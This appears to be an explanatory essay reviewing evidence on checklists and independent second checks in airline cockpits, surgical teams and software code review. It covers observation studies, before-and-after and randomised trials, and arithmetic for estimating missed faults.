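| Follow the layout of the cockpit | Crews lose their place in an arbitrary order |
| Divide a long list into shorter ones | Crews skip or rush long lists |
| Make "checklist complete" the last item | A paper card doesn't show whether a list is finished |

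The guidelines can conflict. For example, the most critical control may not come first in the cockpit's layout, in which case Degani and Wiener usually preferred to put it first on the checklist. They based their advice on observations and general research on human performance, and did not test it in an experiment. The Delta crew's reply already followed the first guideline, so naming a setting is not enough to make someone look at it.

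### Sixty flights watched from the cockpit

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) provides the counts that the earlier study lacked. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit's spare seat. The flights were with three airlines, one of which accounted for only two flights. He tried to record every departure from the airline's written procedures, however small. He and Key Dismukes, a NASA scientist, called these "deviations" rather than errors because some were reasonable, such as delaying a routine callout to listen to a controller.

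| Type of deviation | Number | Average per flight | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 6.5 | 6% |
| Primary procedures, such as navigating and setting up systems | 314 | 5.2 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 15.0 | 18% |

Every flight had at least one deviation, and one had 38. The pilots caught 129 of the 899 deviations, or 14%. Controllers, flight attendants, aircraft systems and Berman himself caught another 32, for a total of 161. On one flight, the first officer swapped the digits of a compass heading and the captain, who was busy taxiing, did not check it. Berman spoke up because the error could have brought the plane into conflict with other aircraft after take-off.

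The two most common checklist deviations removed one of the two chances to catch an omission. In 48 cases, pilots skipped all or part of the flow and used a do-then-verify list as a read-do list, so any item in the flow but not on the list could go undone. In another 43 cases, pilots answered without looking properly. Only one of the 48 and seven of the 43 were caught. When a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, someone corrected the mistake in 10 of 13 cases. A pilot who expects a checklist can notice that it hasn't started, but a checklist answered from habit sounds much like one done properly.

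Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, suggest that crews combine the two steps partly because many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice in a short time, when the second check seems a waste of effort. A pilot who has just set a switch may also answer from the memory of setting it, and can confuse that memory with one from an earlier flight.

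A crew can miss both chances to get an item right. On one of the 60 flights, the first officer forgot a setting for the cabin pressure system, and the crew then missed it on two checklists that included the relevant panel. In 2005 the pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed a wrong pressure setting during their preparations and again on two checklists. They then misunderstood the warning and lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died. Checklists did catch errors on some of the flights that Berman watched. One captain forgot to tune a radio needed for landing, and the crew found the error when they reached that item on the Approach checklist.

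Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the deviations by the first officer who was flying, while first officers who were monitoring caught only 12.1% of the captain's. Berman could not tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or were less willing to mention them. In earlier simulator studies, pilots of both ranks said they most often stayed silent because the error seemed minor, and first officers were less likely to speak up if doing so would embarrass the captain.

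### How serious the deviations were

Crews still did most things correctly. Dismukes and Berman estimate that the error rate was probably well under 1% per opportunity, even if every deviation counts as an error. The estimate depends on how they count opportunities. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, so 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be 1.6% of them. The rate falls below 1% only because each item counts as several opportunities for error, such as not looking, using the wrong words or not replying.

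Dismukes and Berman followed up the outcomes of the 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. Of these, 89% had no discernible outcome beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 2% led to further errors, and 44, or nearly 9%, left the aircraft in a condition the crew needed to correct, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system wrongly set.

The 89% figure reflects the aircraft's other safeguards as well as the crew's skill. If pilots forget to call out that they are 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude, a correctly programmed autopilot will level the aircraft anyway. The callout matters on the rare flight when somebody has programmed the autopilot wrongly. Pilots who answer a checklist item without looking are also usually right, because somebody has usually set the control correctly, so they get little feedback that they have stopped checking.

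The 18% catch rate is lower than in two other studies. Klinect and colleagues (1999) found that crews caught 36% of errors on 314 airline flights, and Thomas and Petrilli (2006) reported 63% in a flight simulator. Dismukes and Berman give two likely reasons. Simulators don't reproduce all the pressures of real flights, and Berman deliberately recorded very minor deviations that other observers would probably have left out.

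The numbers per flight support the second explanation. Klinect and colleagues recorded an average of 1.84 errors per flight, so a 36% catch rate means crews caught about 0.7 errors per flight. Berman recorded 15 deviations per flight, and crews caught about 2.7 of them, which is a lower percentage but about four times as many. Berman's crews caught 52% of wrongly set systems (32 out of 62), which checklists are partly meant to catch. The 18% rate for all deviations does not measure the chance that a crew will catch a dangerous error.

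But some of the deviations that nobody corrected were serious. Eight crews continued to land even though their aircraft was not yet stable, for example in speed or descent, at the height where their airline's rules required them to abandon an unstable approach. All eight stabilised the aircraft before touchdown, one of them only 200 feet above the ground.

### Making it harder to answer without looking

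Dismukes and Berman doubt that simply telling pilots to follow procedures will help much. They recommend pointing at each item, as one pilot already did. Pointing directs both pilots' eyes to the control and slows the reading slightly. They also suggest splitting items that cover more than one thing. At one airline, the item "hydraulics" required pilots to check switches overhead and gauges in front of them, and some looked only at the switches. Splitting such an item makes an omission more obvious but lengthens the list.

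Electronic checklists can reduce how much pilots have to remember. The simplest show which items the crew have completed, and more advanced ones sense some of the settings directly. In a simulator experiment by Rouse, Rouse and Hammer in 1982, pilots made fewer errors with a computerised checklist that sensed the aircraft's state than with a paper one, but they took longer. Only one of Berman's 60 flights used an electronic checklist, so he could not make the same comparison. Pilots using an electronic list may be tempted to skip the flow and wait for the screen to show what they have missed.

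### What the evidence cannot show

Nobody can say from a direct comparison how many accidents checklists prevent, because US rules require airlines to use them and no airline has been randomly assigned to fly without them. The accidents show how an omission can get past a crew who skip or misuse a checklist, but accident investigators don't see the flights on which a crew skipped one and nothing happened, or on which a checklist prevented a crash. Berman's counts don't fill this gap, because he recorded who caught each deviation but not whether they would have caught it without a checklist.

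His counts are also uncertain. Only one observer could fly in each cockpit, so nobody could test whether another would have recorded the same deviations. He used the direction of pilots' heads, not their eyes, to judge whether they were looking. He was sometimes busy taking notes, and he recorded more checklist and procedural deviations on the aircraft he knew best, which suggests he missed some on the others. The crews knew he was watching and may have been more careful than usual.

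Pilots still have good reason to use checklists. The crews of Flight 255 and the Model 299 missed settings they could have caught by glancing at the right control, and a checklist requires little more than the time to read it and look. The evidence is much weaker on how much checklists help and which design protects best. Hospitals adopted surgical checklists recently enough for researchers to compare results with and without them.

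## Checklists in hospitals

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, and hospitals around the world soon adopted it. In some studies, complications fell by more than a third after hospitals introduced a checklist, but in the largest study described here they hardly changed. The results differ partly because the researchers used different methods and partly because a hospital can record a checklist as complete even when the team skipped much of it.

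### Three pauses in an operation

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the checklist and its first large test. The surgical team stops three times and confirms each item aloud.

| Pause | Who takes part | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before the anaesthetic | At least a nurse and an anaesthetist | The patient's identity, consent and operation; the mark on the site; a working pulse oximeter (which measures oxygen in the blood); allergies; breathing risks; preparations for heavy bleeding |
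| Time out, before the first cut | The whole team | Everyone's name and role; the patient, site and operation; what might go wrong; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, surgeon and anaesthetist | The operation's name; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

Most items confirm something that staff should already have done, as on a pilot's do-then-verify list. The exceptions are the introductions and the discussion of likely problems, which many teams would skip without the list. None of the eight hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied had held formal team briefings before using the checklist.

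The checklist could reduce harm by reminding people of steps they might forget. A nurse who hears "sponge count" is less likely to forget to check that no sponge is still inside the patient. The checklist could also make people more willing to speak up. A nurse may hesitate to correct a surgeon, just as first officers caught few of their captains' errors. Speaking up may be easier for someone who has already spoken during the introductions.

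Hospitals may also have to reorganise their work before staff can truthfully confirm a checklist item. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, explains that antibiotics protect a surgical patient only if enough of the drug is in the tissue from the start of the operation to the end. Some of the eight hospitals used to give antibiotics on the ward, where delays were common. Three moved this step to the operating room, and across all eight, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%. A hospital that made this change and later stopped reading the checklist might keep much of the benefit.

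### Catheter infections in Michigan

The best-known early evidence for hospital checklists comes from intensive care. Patients there often have a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) studied a programme in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed.

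The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units had no infections in that quarter. The mean started so far above the median because a few units had very high rates, and units with unusually bad figures tend to improve even if nobody intervenes. This tendency cannot easily explain why the median also fell, or why infections stayed rare for so long. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, reports that the lower rates still held 18 months after the units took part.

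The checklist was only one part of the programme. Staff put all the supplies for inserting a catheter on one cart. Except in emergencies, colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a step. Teams discussed every day which catheters they could remove, and received regular figures on their own infections. The researchers also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives, asking them to stock chlorhexidine. Only 19% of the hospitals had included it in their catheter kits at the start, but six weeks after the letter, 64% kept it on their carts. Without the letter, some doctors would not have had the chlorhexidine that the checklist called for.

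Pronovost and colleagues had no comparison group, because every unit wanted to take part and to choose when to start. The size and persistence of the fall still suggest that the programme worked. However, the researchers did not measure the effect of each part separately, so their figures don't show how much the checklist contributed.

### Eight hospitals before and after

Haynes and colleagues tested the WHO checklist in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Both changes were statistically significant, although fewer than 100 patients died in total.

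The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as counting sponges and confirming the patient's identity. Staff completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. If this improvement explained the better outcomes, the hospitals that changed their practice most should have gained most, but the pattern is mixed. At one hospital in a poorer country, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% of patients to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another, in a rich country, staff completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, which the six steps barely measure, could explain that fall, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

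Even without the hospital that had the large fall in infections, complications across the other seven fell from about 10% to 7%, so that hospital alone did not produce the overall result.

Better use of antibiotics may explain some or all of the fall in wound infections, from 6.2% to 3.4% across the eight hospitals. Haynes and colleagues cite research in which correct use of antibiotics reduced these infections by 33% to 88%. The hospitals' improvement in antibiotic use would therefore have lowered the rate to between about 5.5% and 3.3%.

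A before-and-after study cannot easily separate the effect of a checklist from other changes. The study lasted less than a year, which leaves little time for surgery in general to improve, and US figures for 2007 showed no similar trend. But people may work more carefully when they know they are in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Results were similar whether or not a data collector stood in the operating room, but staff would have known about the new list either way. Besides the list, each hospital had a local researcher to lead the project. The study's organisers gave these researchers feedback on their hospitals' weak points.

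Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reports that four countries had already set up national checklist programmes when the results appeared. Atul Gawande, a Boston surgeon and the study's senior author, urged hospitals to adopt the checklist without delay. This rapid adoption made later research harder because researchers cannot find hospitals without the checklist for a fair comparison in a country that requires it.

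### Little change in Ontario

Ontario provided a much larger test. From July 2010 its hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals, covering three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and three months after. It left out the three months immediately on either side of the start date, so staff had some time to get used to the list.

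After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

The checklists may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death after their introduction runs from 80% to 103% of the earlier odds. This includes a fall of up to a fifth but excludes anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported. If the observed fall was a real effect of the checklists, they prevented about 64 deaths in the three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a study would need nearly 300,000 operations in each period, almost three times as many as Ontario had. The checklists are unlikely to have reduced complications by more than about a tenth.

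Complications fell significantly at six of the 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three. If checklists made no difference anywhere, chance alone would produce two or three significant results in each direction. A researcher who had studied only one of the six might have published it as a success, while one who had studied only a hospital where complications rose might have published nothing.

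### The randomised trial in Norway

Urbach and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown the list to work in a randomised trial. In 2015, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues published such a trial from two Norwegian hospitals, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group starts without the checklist and the groups switch to it one at a time, in random order. The first of five surgical specialties began to use the list after three months, and another followed every three to four weeks. During the switch, some specialties were using the list and others were not, which helps researchers separate its effect from a general improvement over time.

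In the trial, complications followed 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before the list was introduced and 12.4% of the 3,083 operations afterwards. Teams completed all three parts of the list in 2,263 of the later operations, only some parts in 613, and none in 207. The complication rate was 11.5% for the 2,263 operations with a complete list.

The higher figure is the better guide to what happens when a hospital introduces the list. The random order determined when each specialty received the list, but not which teams completed it. Teams may have completed it most often when the patient was stable and nobody was in a hurry.

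These figures imply that about 15% of patients had complications in the other 820 operations, where teams skipped some or all of the checklist. That rate is higher than with a completed checklist, but well below the original 19.9%. The parts these teams completed may have helped, or complications may have fallen for some other reason.

One possible reason is a change in the mix of operations. Orthopaedic surgery, which had far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of those with a complete checklist. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, health, date and other factors, and still found that the odds of a complication were almost twice as high without the checklist. However, this analysis left out operations with an incomplete checklist. Five specialties are also very few groups to randomise. Operations within a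 specialty share staff and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated operations, but the researchers did not calculate how much less.

| Study | Design | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Eight hospitals, before and after | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
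| Haugen and colleagues | Five specialties, random order | 19.9% to 12.4% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |

The starting rates vary so much partly because the Norwegian researchers counted minor complications, while Haynes and colleagues counted only major ones. In Ontario, 61% of the patients went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals, and a fifth of the operations were eye surgery. Less goes wrong in operations like these, so a checklist can prevent less harm. But even among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

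*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) later examined how the list might have worked at one of the Norwegian hospitals. Surgical infections there fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. The share of patients who received antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the share who received warm-air blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. These improvements seem too small to explain the result. The researchers estimated that timely antibiotics cut the odds of infection by nearly half and the blankets by about three-quarters. If those effects are real and independent, treating the extra patients would have lowered the infection rate only to about 6.5%, roughly a quarter of the actual fall. Better teamwork, other changes in care or differences between the patients would have to account for the rest.

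### The dispute over Ontario

Defenders of the checklist replied that Ontario had tested a government mandate, and that many teams had probably not used the list properly. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued this in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial that accompanied the study. The province did not require team training. After June 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, which is hard to believe. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues mention, teams fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Three months may also be too short for a surgical team to change its habits.

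Urbach and colleagues' data address some of these objections. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 used an educational programme or other special measure to introduce the checklist, though the quality of these measures is unknown. Longer and shorter comparison periods gave similar results. Ontario also followed WHO's recommendations and introduced the checklist much as other places did, so its experience may be a better guide for an ordinary hospital than a study with an enthusiastic researcher at every site.

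At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death were 77% lower than before the checklist when teams completed it, and no lower when they completed only part of it. This supports the defenders less than it seems to, because very few treatments of any kind save so many lives. A likelier explanation is that teams skip items in emergencies, when patients are already at the greatest risk of dying. Urbach and colleagues also thought this kind of selection explained much of the difference.

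PSNet's *Postoperative adverse events inconsistently improved* (2017) summarises a review of 25 studies by de Jager and colleagues, who found that complications fell in poorer settings but did not clearly fall in rich countries. In several studies, deaths fell although complications did not, which is odd for a list meant to prevent complications, unless teams had become better at treating them. The reviewers thought that other measures, or changes over time, might explain some of the gains. They also suspected that the early before-and-after studies had overstated the benefit, because of the Hawthorne effect and because journals are more likely to publish successes.

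Some studies with large benefits combined the checklist with team training, so the training may explain part of the benefit. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes an American study by Bliss and colleagues (2012) in which the rate of adverse events was 23.6% in earlier operations, 15.9% in 246 operations after team training alone, and 8.2% (only six cases) in 73 operations with the checklist as well. If the checklist added nothing to the training, a gap as large as the one between 15.9% and 8.2% would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

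Ontario's results are strong evidence that telling hospital staff to use a checklist is unlikely to halve deaths. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of going through every item, because nobody recorded how many Ontario teams did so.

### Compliance in form only

A surgical team can tick a checklist item without discussing it, just as a pilot can respond to the "flaps" item without looking at the lever. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The teams had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but 47% according to the video.

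Every team held the first two pauses, and 80% held the last one. On average, only 76% of the people present stopped what they were doing. The teams left out about half of the items, but a hospital that counted only pauses would have reported excellent compliance. Teams in Ontario could likewise have skipped much of the list while their hospitals reported near-perfect compliance. The study covered planned operations in a single operating room, so the gap between reported and actual compliance may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

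*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a review of 300 studies covering more than seven million operations, found that only 38% of the studies gave any description of how teams completed the checklist. In the other 62%, readers cannot tell whether a checklist failed or nobody used it. Among the studies with a description, the benefits were clearer for communication and safety culture than for complications and deaths. This fits the idea that checklists get teams to talk, but better communication may not always be enough to change what happens to patients.

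Checklists do not prevent every error, even when used carefully. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a review published in December 2025, cites a study in which equipment problems still arose in 33% of orthopaedic operations. Orthopaedics also accounted for about a third of the "never events" (serious errors that hospitals should always be able to prevent) reported to the National Health Service in England between 2012 and 2020. The most common in orthopaedics were wrong implants and operations on the wrong site. The health service had introduced the WHO checklist, which includes a check of the site, in 2009. These reports cover errors that occurred despite the checks, so they do not measure how many errors the checks prevented.

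### Missed steps in simulated crises

In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested whether checklists help operating-room teams remember life-saving steps. In a simulated operating room, 17 teams handled 106 emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

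The same teams worked with and without the checklist, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain this gap. The two conditions also did not differ in training, supplies or hospital policy. The trial is therefore the clearest evidence that a checklist by itself can stop skilled people from leaving out steps.

It is less clear how far the result applies to the WHO list. Arriaga's checklists gave instructions for rare emergencies, much like a pilot's read-do list, while the WHO list mostly confirms steps that staff carry out every day. Staff are probably more likely to forget steps in a rare crisis, so a list can prevent more omissions. The teams also knew whether they had a checklist, and their scores were based on recommended steps, so a list of those steps would naturally raise them. The trial could not show whether more real patients would survive.

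### Checks on the ward and by patients

Many surgical complications begin outside the operating room, which the WHO list doesn't cover. Storesund, Haugen and colleagues added checklists for care before and after surgery in three departments of a Norwegian hospital that already used the WHO list (*Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*). Nurses and doctors completed these lists individually before a patient moved to the next stage of care.

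After the change, the adjusted odds of a complication fell by 27% across all operations, including those where staff did not complete the new checklists. Complications rose slightly over the study period in three surgical units that did not adopt the checklists, so a general improvement in surgery probably does not explain the fall. But the researchers invited departments with committed managers and a good record of using the WHO checklist, and such departments may benefit more from a new checklist than others would.

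A more recent Norwegian trial gives a checklist to patients. One item is a question about whether they take blood-thinning medicine, with instructions on what to do about it and advice to contact the ward if they are unsure. Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Development and implementation of patient safety checklists*, lists enrolment as 8,559 people.

Austarheim, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy*, sent a questionnaire to 700 people from this trial. The checklist made no significant difference to average scores on any of nine measures of health literacy, such as how well people understand health information. Only 345 replied, and many gave the highest possible answers, which left little room for improvement. In interviews for *Surgical patients’ experiences with the Patients’ Safety Checklist (PASC)*, patients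 said the checklist made them more aware of important information and led them to act on it. Neither study measured whether the checklist reduced complications.

### Gawande's case and Bosk's objection

Gawande made the general case for checklists in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). Using Gorovitz and MacIntyre's distinction between ignorance and ineptitude, he argued that medicine now fails more often because people don't apply what they know than because nobody knows what to do. Modern surgery has too many steps for even an expert to remember every time, and further training will not change that. A checklist is an inexpensive way to catch the steps that people forget. Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* advises that such lists must be short, "extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world".

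Some doctors object that checklists replace judgement with box-ticking. Gawande answers that a good list covers only the routine steps, which leaves people freer to think about the difficult ones. The teams in Møller's videos left out half of the list, which suggests that box-ticking is a real problem, but not because teams follow the list too rigidly.

*Reality Check for Checklists* (2009) objected to the popular story that a simple checklist had defeated infections in Michigan. The sociologist Charles Bosk wrote it with colleagues including Pronovost, who had led the Michigan study. They argued that the programme worked because it changed how people behaved towards one another. It persuaded doctors that they could prevent these infections, showed them their own results and supported nurses who challenged them. A manager who believes the simpler story may hand out the checklist without the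 rest of the programme.

In Gawande's study, each hospital had a local leader and introduced the checklist with training, rather than just handing it out. Arriaga's teams missed fewer steps when they used a checklist, without any wider programme. This shows that a checklist can be useful by itself, but not that the checklist alone explains the results in Michigan.

People can also use Bosk's argument to dismiss any evidence against checklists, by crediting the list whenever outcomes improve and blaming poor implementation whenever they don't. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as proper use and filming teams to check whether they meet that standard. They should also compare the outcomes of all patients, including those whose teams skipped the list.

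## Checklists and second readers in software

Programmers also ask colleagues to read their code, often with a checklist of things to look for. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM turned this into a formal procedure called code inspection, in which several people studied the code and then met to go through it. Most organisations now use a lighter form called code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change at a time that suits them and either approves it or asks for corrections. Researchers have tested the checklist and the extra reader separately, and there is better evidence for the extra reader.

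### Hatton's experiment

Les Hatton, a computer scientist at Kingston University, tested a checklist in *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections* (2008). He gave engineers from industry a 62-line program in C with about 26 known faults, and collected 308 inspections over three years. Among the engineers he assigned to work with or without a checklist, the 106 with one found an average of 13.97 faults and the 132 without one found 13.40.

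Researchers usually judge such a gap by dividing it by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if other engineers repeated the experiment. A result above about 2 is statistically significant. A 2007 draft of the paper gives this ratio as 0.055, but the paper's own figures give about 0.85. Both are below 2, so Hatton's conclusion stands. If the checklist made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of at least 0.57 faults about 40% of the time.

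With the corrected figure, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 fewer faults found with the checklist to 1.9 more. The experiment could therefore have missed an increase of up to about seven percentage points in the share of faults found. The engineers differed far more, by a factor of ten in the number of faults they found per unit of time.

A different checklist might have worked better. The program was also short, and a checklist might help more in a large one, where a reader can forget to check for a whole category of fault.

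### Other trials of review checklists

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a 160-line change to a Java program. The change contained two security flaws. It wrote a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. Some reviewers received no special instructions. The rest were told to look for security flaws, and some of them also received a checklist.

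| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a seven-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) The instruction raised the chance of finding a given flaw from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is a large effect for one sentence of instructions. Braz and colleagues say it made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

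The checklists did not help significantly, although both had items that pointed to these two flaws and the seven-item list included only items relevant to the change. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 15 percentage points. Two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment quit before the end, so the results come from unusually patient reviewers.

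Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance*, compared a plain checklist, a guided one that led reviewers through the code step by step, and no list. The 67 developers, most of whom had little experience of code review, found on average only 7.0% of the faults with no list, 9.7% with the plain list and 7.3% with the guided one.

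The guided list looked best on a small change and the plain list on one of two large changes. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, quotes Wurzel Gonçalves as saying that in complex code the guided list "limits the individual approach". That explanation is plausible, but the researchers made many comparisons, so a few would favour one list by chance. The guided list's advantage on the small change also disappeared when they adjusted for factors such as stress and time spent.

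*Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* (Strickroth, November 2026) reports a trial in a first-year programming course in Munich. For each assignment, student reviewers randomly received a checklist, a model solution, test results or no help. Students with a checklist recognised 45% of the incorrect programs, compared with 33% for students with no help, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, students recognised 92% of the correct programs but only 35% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was 3.67 out of 4.

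In 35 of the reviews, students had downloaded the program, which let them run it. They judged 83% of these programs correctly, compared with 59% of the others. Strickroth did not assign anyone to download the files, so those who did may have been the more careful students.

Older results are mixed. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates using a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms. They also cite *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), in which Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference between checklist and unguided reading. A checklist may help some readers with some code, but none of the larger trials found a clear benefit from adding one.

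### Why a cockpit list may not carry over

A pilot who reaches "flaps" on a checklist can check the setting with one look at the lever, so the main difficulty is remembering to check it.

An item on a code checklist might be "Are all array indexes within bounds?" To answer it, the reader has to find every array access, work out what values each index can take, and compare them with the array's length. Someone who does this carelessly will answer "yes" in good faith. The item identifies the kind of fault to look for, but experienced engineers already know that arrays have bounds, and they miss such faults because the search is hard.

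The reviewers' reasons in the security experiment fit this account. When those who had been asked to look for security flaws missed MD5, they usually said they didn't know enough about it. A general reminder to check the encryption doesn't help a reviewer who thinks MD5 is safe. Several reviewers who had no instructions said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. A one-sentence instruction was enough to redirect reviewers' attention, which may be why adding 22 checklist items achieved so little.

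Some software tasks are much more like preparing an aircraft. Before releasing a new version, a team may need to confirm that it has made a backup, changed the version number, switched off the debugging output and updated the database. Each item has a right answer that somebody can look up in seconds, and a skilled person can forget any item after an interruption. The evidence from cockpits and simulated surgical crises is more relevant to these tasks than Hatton's. A read-do list makes sense for restoring a system after a rare failure, as it does for an emergency in flight.

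If a checklist item has a definite answer, a computer can often check it. Suppose a team releases a program with its debugging output switched on, adds an item to the release checklist, and then makes the same mistake again. This time it writes a script that blocks the release if the setting is wrong. The team can then delete the item, which keeps the list short. An automatic search can also replace the item "Does this change use MD5?", although it will flag harmless uses, such as detecting accidental damage to a file. A human reader still has to judge whether the program does what its users need.

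### What a second reader adds

In Hatton's study, individual engineers found about 53% of the faults and pairs found 76%. An individual therefore missed about 47%. If two engineers miss faults independently, both will miss the same fault about 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47), so a pair should find about 78%, close to the observed figure.

The small shortfall is about what one would expect if some faults were harder to see than others. Suppose each reader has a 67% chance of catching any fault in the easier half and a 39% chance for the harder half. The average is still 53%, but a pair would now find 76% of the faults. This doesn't prove that differences in difficulty caused the shortfall, because working in pairs can also change how people read.

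Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, found a less encouraging result among professional developers working on a commercial product. They varied the size and number of inspection teams and found no significant effect on the share of faults detected. People may read less carefully when they know that others will read the same code. Pieces of real code also differ so much that a moderate benefit would be hard to detect. Hatton avoided that problem by giving everyone the same program, but his engineers knew it was an exercise.

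### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two readers who work separately can also estimate how many faults they both missed by comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Let N be the unknown total number of faults. The first reader finds a of them, the second finds b, and q faults appear on both lists. If the readers are independent, the second should catch the same share of the first reader's faults as of all the faults:

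q / a = b / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N = ab / q

For Hatton's pair, a = 7, b = 9 and q = 3, so the estimate is 7 × 9 / 3 = 21. Together the readers found 7 + 9 − 3 = 13 different faults, which suggests that eight remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. It would have been about 32 if the lists had shared two faults instead of three, and about 16 if they had shared four. If they had shared none, the formula would have given no answer.

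The estimate also tends to be too low, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a program has 20 faults, and two readers each have a 90% chance of catching each of ten easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of ten hard ones. On average, each reader finds ten faults, and about 8.2 appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. The readers have already found 11.8, so they would conclude that almost nothing is left, when about eight faults remain.

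The estimate can also be too high if readers specialise. If one concentrates on security and the other on arithmetic, their lists will overlap very little. Specialising is still worthwhile because it finds more faults. The formula is safest when used as a warning that many more faults probably remain if two readers working in the same way each find many but few in common.

### How layers of checks combine

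The same arithmetic applies to any series of checks. If a program has N faults, and two independent checks catch shares d₁ and d₂ of them, the number left is:

N × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

If a program has 100 faults and two independent checks each catch 53% of them, about 22 remain. But if the second check catches exactly the same faults as the first, 47 remain, as many as after one check. Real pairs of checks usually fall between these two cases.

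A weak check that looks for different faults can therefore be more useful than a strong one that repeats earlier work. If the first check leaves 47 faults, an independent check that catches 20% would remove about nine, while one that catches 53% of all faults but has the same blind spots as the first would remove none. This is a reason to combine a human reader with tests and bounds checks instead of asking a third person to read the code in the same way. But tests based on the author's misconception add little, and so does a review by a colleague who learned the wrong rule from the author.

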